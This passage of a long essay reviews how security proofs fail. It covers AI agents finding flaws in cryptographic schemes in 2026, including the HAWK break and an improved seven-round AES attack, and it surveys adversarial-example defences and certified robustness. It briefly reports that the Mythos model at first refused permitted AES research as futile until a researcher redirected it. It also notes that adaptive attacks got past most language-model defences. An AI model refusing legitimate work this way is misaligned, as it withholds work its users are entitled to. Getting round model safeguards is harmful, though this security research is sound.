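For most of this history, checking someone else's proof was slow and brought little reward, which helps explain the delays in the first table. By 2026 AI agents had changed that. *AI grinding*, by the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, describes a method he developed and then refined with the mathematician Bartosz Naskrecki. Agents propose many possible attacks, most of which fail, and the researchers trust none of them until a test or calculation confirms it.

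One that succeeded concerned a scheme, published in a journal in August 2026, for computing on encrypted data. Olejnik began examining it that month and found the failure the same day. Schemes of this type hide a secret s in equations of the form b = a × s + e, where e is random noise. This scheme also passed the noise through an encoding, which removed the noise for a whole family of distributions that the designers' conditions allowed. That leaves b = a × s, which usually lets anyone compute the secret key from the public key. The claimed reduction from a standard lattice problem was also wrong.

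Olejnik gives two more examples. In an electronic voting protocol, voters are supposed to be able to fake a receipt for anyone pressuring them, but the fake receipts differ statistically from real ones under every permitted setting. In a commitment scheme, which should fix a hidden message so that nobody can change it later, the receiver's check allows a multiplier of zero. The check then becomes 0 = 0, so the sender can reveal any message.

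These attacks exploit mistakes in how the designers used the hard problem that the system relies on, and none of them solves the problem itself. The zero multiplier is much like the unchecked numbers in HMQV. Olejnik doesn't report how many papers the agents examined without finding anything, so we can't tell much from the examples about how common such mistakes are, but they do show that finding one can now take just a day.

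### Proofs for 123 software libraries

AI has also reduced the human effort needed to write machine-checked proofs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) estimates that earlier projects took years of work, with about three person-years for the verified compiler CompCert, and about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for the verified core of the operating system seL4. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reported that its model Claude, working largely on its own, had written a complete machine-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines.

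In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) explained why AI models are well suited to writing proofs. A model may produce nonsense, but a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Users need to trust only the checker, which is a small program.

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically turned existing tests into formal statements covering every input of up to 64 megabytes. There are about 2 to the power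 537 million such inputs, so testing can try only a tiny fraction of them. The proofs run to about 180 million lines.

Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, and prepared fixes. One of the bugs, in the widely used library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow a block of memory.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 ways of calling the libraries and assume a particular model of the processor and operating system. They show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A cryptographic program could meet this specification and still be insecure. If Bob's software omits the check that HMQV needs, for example, it gives away his private key without crashing. A stronger result needs a stronger specification. The project has one example,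 reported by OpenNET, in which Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression method zlib follows its published standard.

### What cheap proofs repair

Easy and reliable checking repairs one of the five parts of a security claim, the proof. The theorems for OCB2, XLS and the batch test for RSA signatures could not have passed such a check as stated, because they were false. If conferences required a machine-checked proof with every paper, authors would find such errors before publication, when they are easiest to fix.

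Machine checking also helps with the description of the system, but only in part. A tool forces the author to write down every step, and a proof about compiled code applies to the program that runs. But Lindell could have had a flawless machine-checked proof for Bluetooth pairing and still missed the attack, because his description left out the coordinates.

People still have to interpret a theorem after a machine has checked it. A checker would have accepted Bellare's theorem about NMAC, which was true. His mistake came afterwards, when he worked out what it meant for MD5. A tool that calculates exact bounds can make a gap of 2⁴¹⁶ hard to overlook, but it cannot make the gap smaller or stop a company from advertising the theorem without mentioning the gap.

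Machine checking does not make the security definition any more likely to be right. If the definition omits timing, or a computer that acts as both client and server, the proof omits them too. The user also declares the hardness assumption, and the machine does not check it. Every step of a proof that breaking a system is as hard as factoring would remain valid even if someone found a fast way to factor.

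## When the assumed hard problem turns out easier (2013 to 2026)

The evidence for a hardness assumption is a record of failed attacks, as it is for AES, so every conditional proof rests on heuristic evidence. A reduction adds real support if many people have studied the assumed hard problem for a long time, but it may add almost none if the designer invented the problem for that scheme.

### Assumptions made to fit the system

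Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Tauman Kalai raised this worry in their 2016 position paper *Cryptographic Assumptions*. They complained of a sharp rise in new assumptions, some so complicated that they were hard to distinguish from the systems they supported. In the extreme case, a designer gives a correct but worthless proof that a new system is secure by assuming that nobody can forge its signatures. A less obvious version assumes that an adversary who has seen many values of a certain kind can't produce another, when those values are more or less the system's signatures.

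Goldwasser and Kalai wanted assumptions that make sense without reference to the system. Mathematicians who have never heard of the system can then work on the problem. Such an assumption can still be false, but more people will be looking for the mistake.

### Multilinear maps

The Diffie-Hellman exchange lets two people agree on a key after each has published one number. A multilinear map would let a larger group do the same. Suppose four people have secret numbers a, b, c and d and publish gᵃ, gᵇ, gᶜ and gᵈ. The map can combine any three of the published numbers. From the last three, it returns h^(bcd), where h is another public number. The first person raises this to the power a to get the key, h^(abcd), and the other three compute the same key the same way. An eavesdropper can combine three of the published numbers but not all four.

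Dan Boneh and Alice Silverberg described the uses of such maps in 2003 without having an example. Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry and Shai Halevi published the first plausible one in 2013, and within months cryptographers used it to propose a general method of obfuscation, which hides how a program works while leaving it usable. The security proofs for systems built on the map assumed that certain new problems about the map itself were hard. The main evidence for this was that the map's designers had tried to solve them and failed. The designers had found a partial weakness involving disguised versions of zero, but it didn't seem to affect the key exchange.

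Jean-Sébastien Coron and two colleagues published a second map in 2013 that appeared to avoid the weakness. By early 2015, Jung Hee Cheon and colleagues had extended the earlier attack and broken that map completely. Yupu Hu and Huiwen Jia then broke the key exchange based on the original map, and a repaired version of the second map was also broken. The theorems were still true, but the problems they assumed were hard had turned out to be easy.

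In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve obfuscation without these maps, from assumptions that cryptographers had studied for longer. The early proofs were somewhat useful for showing what a good map would make possible, but anyone who had relied on them for secrecy would have lost it.

### SIKE

A large quantum computer could quickly factor numbers and break elliptic-curve systems, so in 2016 NIST invited designs for post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but should resist attacks by quantum ones. One entry, SIKE, used isogenies, which are maps from one elliptic curve to another. Each user takes a secret walk from a public starting curve through a huge network of curves and publishes the curve where it ends. Finding a walk between two given curves seems very hard, even for a quantum computer.

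Two users also had to combine their walks to get a shared key, so each published where their walk had sent certain known points. SIKE's security thus depended on a special problem in which the attacker gets these points as a hint. Christophe Petit showed in 2017 that the hint helped an attacker against some unusual variants, but not against SIKE as proposed.

In early July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its selection process. Before the end of the month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a private key for the smallest proposed version, which was meant to be as hard to break as AES-128, in about an hour on a single processor core. Breaking the largest version took less than a day. Their method relied on a theorem about elliptic curves that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, before SIKE was designed. Most of the people who had been trying to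 break SIKE hadn't known about the theorem or hadn't seen that it applied.

The plain problem, without SIKE's extra points, is still unsolved, and other systems rely on it. The Merkle-Hellman knapsack failed in a similar way, when the special version of the problem needed for encryption was broken but the general problem was not. Earlier in 2022, Ward Beullens had also broken the smallest version of Rainbow, a finalist for NIST's signature standard, in a weekend on a laptop.

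Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, but they combined it with an elliptic-curve key exchange, so an attacker would have had to break both. The 2022 attack on SIKE therefore did not expose that traffic.

### HAWK

HAWK was a signature system in a later NIST competition, which began in 2022. It relied on the simplest lattice, the grid of points whose coordinates are all whole numbers. The private key was an unusual set of arrows that generates the grid, and the public key described only the arrows' lengths and the angles between them.

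In two dimensions, the arrows might be (1, 1) and (2, 3). Their squared lengths are 2 and 13, and multiplying matching coordinates and adding gives 1 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 5, which fixes the angle. The public key is the three numbers 2, 5 and 13. To recover the ordinary grid from them, someone has to find a combination of the arrows with length 1, which means finding whole numbers x and y with

2x² + 10xy + 13y² = 1.

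One answer is x = 3 and y = −1. Anyone can find it by trial and error in two dimensions, but the main version of HAWK had 1,024. Finding such an answer is an example of the lattice isomorphism problem, which requires recognising a known lattice in disguise.

HAWK's designers, Léo Ducas and three colleagues, gave two reductions in 2022. The first showed that, for certain settings, recovering a typical private key is as hard as recovering the hardest one, but it did not establish how hard that is. The second, in the random oracle model, showed that anyone who could forge signatures could also solve the "one more short vector" problem, in which an adversary is given many short lattice vectors and must find a new one. A HAWK signature essentially gives its reader a short vector, so this assumption was close to the kind Goldwasser and Kalai had warned about.

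Human researchers soon came close to an attack. In 2024 Hengyi Luo and three colleagues studied the symmetries of HAWK's lattice, which are ways to move the grid onto itself, such as turning a chessboard by 90 degrees. They showed that anyone who could compute a certain kind of symmetry from the public key could find the private key. They could compute only a weaker kind, but this was enough to refute the "one more short vector" assumption, because a symmetry preserves lengths and so turns one short vector into another. This removed the basis of HAWK's proof against forgery, although nobody could yet forge a signature.

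Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a usable symmetry. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes how several copies of the model read the literature, did calculations and exchanged messages for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. One copy rejected the crucial idea as infeasible before another made it work. The person supervising them had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and gave mostly organisational advice.

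For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had offered as a challenge, the expected work for recovering a private key fell by a factor of 67 million, from about 2⁶⁴ operations to about 2³⁸. The Hacker News (2026) reported an expected running time of three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. If each operation took equally long, the older method would have needed some 28,000 years on the same machine. The larger versions that HAWK's designers intended for use remained out of reach, because the new attack still takes exponential time. But the attack roughly halved their security level in bits, and restoring it would have meant doubling the key size of a scheme whose main attraction had been its small size and speed.

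The designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum. Anthropic had sent them the attack in June, so they had more than those 17 hours to decide. The attack did not affect NIST's other candidates or lattice cryptography in general.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, was struck by how ordinary the attack's methods were. Mythos had applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone before it. HAWK had passed two rounds of public review, so the reviewers probably missed the attack more because they lacked time and attention than because the theory was missing.

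### Seven rounds of AES

Anthropic's second result concerned AES-128, which encrypts in ten rounds. Cryptanalysts had long known how to attack a seven-round version faster than by trying every key. The attack compares results with a huge table prepared in advance, and one stage had to try 256 possibilities for one value. Mythos found a way to make the comparison without guessing that value. The new comparison takes longer to compute, but after some further improvements the whole attack was 200 to 800 times faster than before.

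The attack puts no deployed system at risk. It does not work against the full ten rounds, and even against seven rounds the victim would have to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ plaintexts of the attacker's choice, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion encryptions per second.

Mythos had at first refused to look for such an attack. It wrote that AES was the most studied block cipher and that there was nothing easy to find, and it began serious work only after a researcher told it to look for new ideas. Human cryptanalysts presumably reason the same way when they choose what to work on. A long record of failed attacks can thus discourage further attempts, which makes the years without a successful attack weaker evidence that the cipher is secure.

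The HAWK result was also easier to check than the AES one, because anyone can run the HAWK program and see whether it recovers a key. Nobody can run the AES attack, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that the method, which Mythos had found in a week, was correct. Green expected such checking to slow the field down.

Other ciphers did worse than AES. LEA, a cipher for small devices that is part of an international standard, has 24 rounds. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of plaintexts. Anthropic reported one that needs fewer than 2³⁰ plaintexts and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Full LEA has 11 more rounds than the attack covers, but the advance is much larger than the one against AES, as one might expect for a cipher that fewer people had studied.

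### Reductions can carry bad news

Designers use a reduction from problem A to problem B to argue that B is hard because A is. But if someone finds a fast method for B, the same reduction turns it into a fast method for A.

Oded Regev had published a reduction of this sort in 2002, from a lattice problem to the dihedral coset problem. In that problem, a quantum computer has to find a fixed number s, given many quantum states that each combine a random number x with x + s. One could read the reduction as evidence that finding s is hard, or as a plan for attacking lattices.

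On 31 July 2026, three days after the HAWK announcement, a researcher named Simon posted a draft of a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. The security company Keyfactor noted that the algorithm would have undermined ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main post-quantum standards NIST issued in 2024 for key agreement and signatures. Both rely on lattice problems related to learning with errors. Existing reductions would have turned the algorithm into a way to solve those problems, so Simon did not have to attack either standard directly.

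Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry refuted the draft on 15 August. Similarly, in April 2024 Yilei Chen announced a quantum algorithm for some cases of learning with errors, and eight days later two other researchers independently found an error in it. Each failure adds only a little to the case for lattices, because an error in one argument doesn't show that no correct argument exists.

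### The four lattice papers of 30 November

An unreleased version of Claude made further discoveries about lattices in the autumn, and rumours spread for two weeks that an AI had broken RSA. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers, none of them about RSA. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported that three of them support the security of lattice-based encryption. The fourth describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

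The attack exploits the regular structure that makes these standards efficient. Learning with errors uses a large table of numbers, which are all independent in an unstructured system. In ML-KEM, the table consists of blocks in which each row is a shifted copy of the row above, apart from some changes of sign. The table in the middle version of ML-KEM has 589,824 entries, of which only 2,304 are independent.

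Designers knew that this structure might help an attacker. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) quotes the official security analysis of Kyber, the design that became ML-KEM, as reassuring readers that the best known attacks "do not make use of the structure in the lattice". This statement described failed attacks and was true when the designers wrote it.

The new attack weakens that reassurance but doesn't make a break more likely soon. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of cryptographers that saw the results before publication, estimated that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the weakest versions of the standards. The panel called it "galactic", a term for algorithms whose advantage appears only at a scale nobody could ever reach. It found no improvement for ordinary computers or against unstructured lattices. The panel expected researchers to make the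 attack more efficient but could not say by how much.

People drew different lessons from the result. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind the two standards over the long run. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda thought the result should increase confidence if anything, because the AI companies were evidently looking at ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and this was the best they had found. Both views are reasonable. The attack shows that the structure matters in principle, and the enormous amount of computation it needs shows that a very capable attacker made no practical headway. The review panel advised users to combine systems with different mathematical foundations, so that one discovery could not defeat them all.

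### The disclosures of December 2026

Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA issued a more urgent warning, advising everyone who runs or supplies US national security systems to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the wording and the first reactions. The NSA wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and that these discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed a significant threat. On the same day, the NSA and two other US bodies said jointly that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". None of the three named the affected systems.

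Outsiders looked for clues in the NSA's detailed advice. The agency told operators to search their systems for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521, but not for RSA. Valsorda inferred that the widely used 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA could have issued the same list without any new attack. Its earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits.

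In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin mostly agreed with Valsorda and took the advice on RSA as a sign that AI had made no progress on factoring. A better attack on elliptic curves could still leave the larger curves secure. The best published methods need about 2¹²⁸ steps for a 256-bit curve and 2¹⁹² for a 384-bit one. To illustrate, if a new method halved both exponents, the smaller curve would take 2⁶⁴ steps, which a rich attacker can manage, and the larger would take 2⁹⁶, which nobody can. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and was more cautious, telling people to assume that the danger extended to anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

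Google's reaction gave some support to Valsorda. On 3 December 2026, Chrome's security team announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* that from 15 March 2027 the browser would stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use the 256-bit curve P-256. These authorities vouch for the identity of websites, so an attacker who forged a signature from one of them could impersonate any site.

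On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the government had been referring to their work. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses that had always existed in the underlying mathematics. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and had nothing to do with the lattice papers. They named no algorithm and said they would not publish their methods. They brought forward the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

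Press reports have since identified the affected system as elliptic-curve cryptography. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption*, relayed a *New York Times* report of 7 December that Anthropic had known of the weakness since at least October and that OpenAI had reproduced it in November. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) adds, from the same report, that exploiting the flaw does not require a quantum computer. The phrase "weaker version" would fit the 256-bit curves, but neither company has confirmed this.

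If the reports are right, the proofs for systems based on these curves are still valid but guarantee less than before. An attacker who could carry out the attack could forge signatures on software updates and read old messages that someone had recorded. The web traffic from the 2019 SIKE test would then have lost both layers of protection. Newer connections are better protected. About 70% of browser traffic reaching Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM, usually together with an elliptic curve. Martin describes the elliptic curve as protection in case ML-KEM fails, but in December 2026 it looked as if the curve might be the one to fail, leaving ML-KEM to protect the traffic.

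### What a record of failed attacks is worth

Cryptographers had studied elliptic-curve systems for 41 years without finding the flaw. To judge whether this undermines the practice of trusting old problems, it helps to ask how likely they were to find a flaw if there was one.

Suppose one in five new systems has a serious weakness, and reviewers examine one system for several years and find nothing. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the system has a serious weakness anyway depends heavily on how good the reviewers are at finding such weaknesses.

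| Chance that the reviewers would find an existing weakness | Chance of a weakness after they find nothing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 18.4% |

In the last row, years of review have barely changed the original 20%. The same record can belong in the first row for one kind of weakness and in the last row for another. SIKE's reviewers were good at the attacks they knew, but few of them would have thought of Kani's theorem. HAWK's record was strong evidence about attacks that a busy specialist could find, but much weaker evidence about what tireless agents could find in 60 hours. Failed attacks are evidence only about attackers of similar ability, and attackers have just become much more capable.

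Some problems are also more exposed to new attacks than others. Green pointed out that ciphers such as AES are deliberately messy, so even a more intelligent attacker may find little structure to exploit. Public-key systems need a problem with enough structure to let the owner of the private key reverse the computation, and people have found only a handful of these. Green thought that too few people had worked on them, even on factoring, to rule out better attacks.

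Green still hoped for a good outcome. The world was already replacing its public-key systems, so he could think of no better time for powerful cryptanalysis to arrive, and in the best case it would give people confidence in the problems that survive. Hurst was also excited that AI could test assumptions that proofs leave open. The table supports them, because a system that resists much better attackers belongs in a higher row. Green's exception was the case where AI defeats every known hard problem, which nobody can rule out.

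The public will benefit from such tests only if it hears about them. In their statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. The companies also wrote that they were making their models less likely to help with new attacks on widely used cryptography. According to a *New York Times* report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and confine it to a small team in close contact with the agency. Such caution is reasonable while banks and websites are still changing their systems, but it also means that outside cryptographers may be testing the replacements with weaker tools than the best that exist, much as they did when IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret.

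## Machine-learning defences with and without proofs (2013 to 2026)

Researchers who defend machine-learning systems have also relied on both failed attacks and theorems as evidence of security, but for little more than a decade. Much of the early work was on image classifiers, programs that give a picture a label such as "cat" or "stop sign".

### Adversarial examples

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make an accurate classifier mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that people saw no difference. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as a picture that is close to an ordinary one by some measure of distance and that the classifier mislabels.

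A computer stores a colour picture as three numbers per pixel, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. Some researchers limit how far the attacker may change any one number, often to 0.031, or 8 of the 256 brightness levels. Others limit the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Tiny changes to an input matter because there are so many of them. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 150,000 numbers by 1 or −1, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is positive. An attacker who moves every number by 0.002 in the right direction shifts the total by 300. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that real networks behave in a largely linear way, so small changes add up in them too.

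Most papers assume that the attacker knows the whole network. The attacker calculates the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value makes the right label less likely, then changes every value slightly in that direction. The attacker may repeat both steps thousands of times.

### Defences without proofs

In 2015 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation. They trained one network, then trained a second on the first one's output probabilities instead of the correct labels. During training, the networks divided their internal scores by a constant, such as 100, before converting them to probabilities. The finished network skipped the division. On one network, the defence cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to less than 0.5%.

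Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed in 2016 that the protection came largely from rounding. Without the division, a lead of 1 point became a lead of 100, and the computer rounded the resulting probability to exactly 1. The computed gradient was then zero, so the usual attacks had no direction to follow. Carlini and Wagner calculated the gradient from the scores instead of the probabilities, and their attacks succeeded every time.

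Many later defences had the same weakness. Nine papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, claimed without proof that their defences resisted an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Athalye and colleagues examined all nine and found that seven relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker. They defeated six of these seven completely and one partly.

Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each number in the picture with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000. A small change to the number usually leaves the row unchanged, so the attacker gets no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the defence as designed but calculated the gradient as if each digit rose smoothly from 0 to 1. Their attack using this approximation reduced the accuracy to zero.

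| Defence | What it does to the picture | Accuracy under attack, as claimed | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each number into a row of digits | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Drops pixels and fills them in, or rebuilds the picture from patches of others | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes its size and adds a border | 32.8% | 0% |
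| PixelDefend | Moves it toward more typical pictures | 46% | 9% |

(The second and third defences used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The others used CIFAR-10, which has smaller pictures and ten categories.)

The two methods that withstood attack both used adversarial training, in which developers attack their own network during training and teach it the correct labels for the resulting pictures. The better of the two labelled 47% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under attack. Combining weak defences helped much less, and *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that combinations were not significantly harder to defeat than their individual parts.

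Athalye and colleagues urged designers to test each defence with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks built for that defence. By 2020, nearly all designers did so. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated all thirteen recent defences they examined, using only known techniques. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried.

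One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, deliberately made the network's output jump at every tiny change to the picture. Its designers claimed 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when it was combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the picture. Accuracy fell to 0.16%, far below that of adversarial training alone.

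Another defence added noise to a picture and raised an alarm if the network's scores changed too much. Its designers claimed to detect 71.4% of adversarial examples, but it detected none after the attackers imitated the scores of an ordinary picture from another category. One elaborate classifier was so erratic that it mislabelled even unaltered pictures 5 to 10% of the time, so an attacker could keep submitting the same picture until it was mislabelled. Another defence included the step log(exp(y)), which mathematically equals y but disrupted the gradient calculation, and deleting that step was enough to break the defence.

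Together the two studies weakened 20 of 22 defences. The ciphers in Biham and Shamir's book fared better, with four of eight designs or families failing badly. A choice of easy targets is also less likely to explain the result for the defences, because Athalye and colleagues included every qualifying paper from one conference, and Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they had initially selected.

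Better testing rules still could not show conclusively that a defence worked. Athalye and colleagues had listed five warning signs of a useless gradient, such as random guessing finding adversarial examples that the gradient misses. They cautioned that the list might miss some cases, but other researchers began to treat a defence without these signs as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, concluded that the list does miss cases and can't serve as a conclusive test. Defences for language models have had similar problems. In 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues tested a dozen and, by adapting their attacks to each one, got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

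### Randomized smoothing

Other researchers looked for defences with proofs. Randomized smoothing, the most widely used of these, has the network label many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues proved a guarantee for it. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the strongest guarantee possible without further knowledge of the network.

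1. The developer trains an ordinary classifier on noisy pictures, because it would otherwise do badly on them.
2. To label a new picture, the program makes many copies and adds random noise to every number in each. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
3. The classifier labels all the copies, and the most common label becomes the answer.
4. The program estimates p_A, the probability of the most common label, and p_B, the probability of the runner-up.
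5. It calculates the certified radius

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. The theorem guarantees that changing the picture by a straight-line distance of less than R cannot alter the answer.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and 90% of the noisy copies get the label "cat". The program treats all other labels together as the runner-up, so p_B is 10%. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, which gives R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

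The proof shows that the easiest classifier to fool, among those consistent with these figures, is one that separates "cat" from everything else with a flat boundary. If 90% of the copies fall on the "cat" side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the picture, a distance of 0.64. Moving the picture 0.3 toward the boundary leaves about 75% of the copies on the "cat" side, and moving it 0.64 leaves exactly half. Every other classifier that labels 90% of the original copies "cat" does at least as well.

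This argument assumes nothing about the network and sets no limit on the attacker's computing power. Like the proof for the one-time pad, it therefore needs no hardness assumption. The result has a small chance of being wrong because the program can only estimate the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies and accepted a 0.1% risk of error per picture. In the example, allowing for that risk lowers the radius from 0.64 to about 0.63. Even if all 100,000 copies got the same label, the program could certify a radius of only about 1.9.

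Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. Certifying one picture took 110 seconds, so certifying all 50,000 test pictures would take more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. *RRISE* (2026) tries to cut this time by training a second network to predict the outcome of the vote.

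### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The biggest improvement came from better components. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing image generator to remove the noise from each copy and an existing classifier to label the result, without training either. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, noticed that the cleaned images often differed from the originals, and trained the classifier on the cases where this misled it most.

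Low noise keeps the classifier accurate but allows only small certified radii, while high noise allows larger radii but makes the classifier less accurate. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the noise level can differ between pictures as long as it stays constant within the certified radius. They use one smoothed classifier to choose the noise level and another to label the picture, and they checked their proofs in Lean.

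Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid sampling by limiting how fast the network's scores can change. If a score can't change by more than the picture changes, a score 0.8 above the dividing line between two labels certifies a radius of 0.8. Designers calculate the network's limit by multiplying the limits of all its layers, so ten layers that can each double a change give a limit of 1,024. That makes the certified radius tiny, even if the network never amplifies any change that much. Hu and colleagues therefore build their layers from operations that never increase distances.

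| Method | Ordinary accuracy on ImageNet | Certified at radius 0.5 | Certified at radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 67% and 57% | 49% | 37% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 82.8% and 77.1% | 71.1% | 54.3% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 79% | 74% | 64% |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | 41.0% | – | 22.4% |

(Two figures for ordinary accuracy refer to separate settings for the two radii.)

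Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest figures in the table, but they tested only 100 pictures, so the margin of error is about nine points either way. Their lead over the 2022 result at radius 0.5 could easily be due to chance. Hu and colleagues report the lowest figures, but their certificates have no sampling error.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher numbers when distance is instead measured as the sum of the absolute changes. On CIFAR-10 it reports 85.0% at radius 1, compared with 59.4% for the best earlier method it lists. The method replaces the network near each picture with a linear approximation, so these figures are guarantees only if the method also bounds the approximation's error.

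### Where the certificates stop

A radius of 1.0 is small. An attacker could reach it by changing 1,000 numbers by 8 brightness levels each. A change of that size, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, alters each number by less than one level. The attackers who broke the unproved defences could often change every number by 8 levels, a distance of about 12 on a picture of that size.

Real attackers don't have to keep to small distances. Suppose a white picture contains a black vertical line one pixel wide and 224 pixels high. Shifting the line one pixel sideways switches 448 pixels between black and white, a distance of about 37, yet a viewer would hardly notice. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts.

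They also stress that a certificate doesn't show that the label is right. If an attacker has already altered a picture so that 90% of its noisy copies get the wrong label, the program certifies that label, again with a radius of 0.64. A classifier that gives every picture the same label would get a certificate for every picture. Cullen and colleagues fear that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security", and that an attacker who can see them learns where adversarial examples might be.

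Their warning is fair, but it concerns how people interpret the theorem. A certificate is useful if the user knows that the original picture was genuine and that an attacker could have changed it only slightly, but someone who accepts pictures from strangers usually knows neither.

Rounding can also make a certificate false. The theorems are about exact numbers, but computers keep only a limited number of digits. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found adversarial examples for networks that a verification program had certified as safe, because the program did not account for rounding in the network's own calculations. In 2022 Václav Voráček and Matthias Hein constructed a classifier for which randomized smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example existed at a distance of 0.8. Adding noise to a stored number can leave traces of the original in the last digits, and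 the classifier used these traces. They also proposed a sound version of randomized smoothing that is about as fast.

An ordinary network is unlikely to exploit such traces by accident, but a malicious developer could build one that does. Lean would not detect this when checking a proof about exact numbers.

### Differential privacy and InstaHide

The cryptographic method has had more success in protecting the personal data that people use to train models or compile statistics. In 2006 the cryptographer Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues published the definition that became known as differential privacy. A randomized procedure M satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's data and any set S of possible results,

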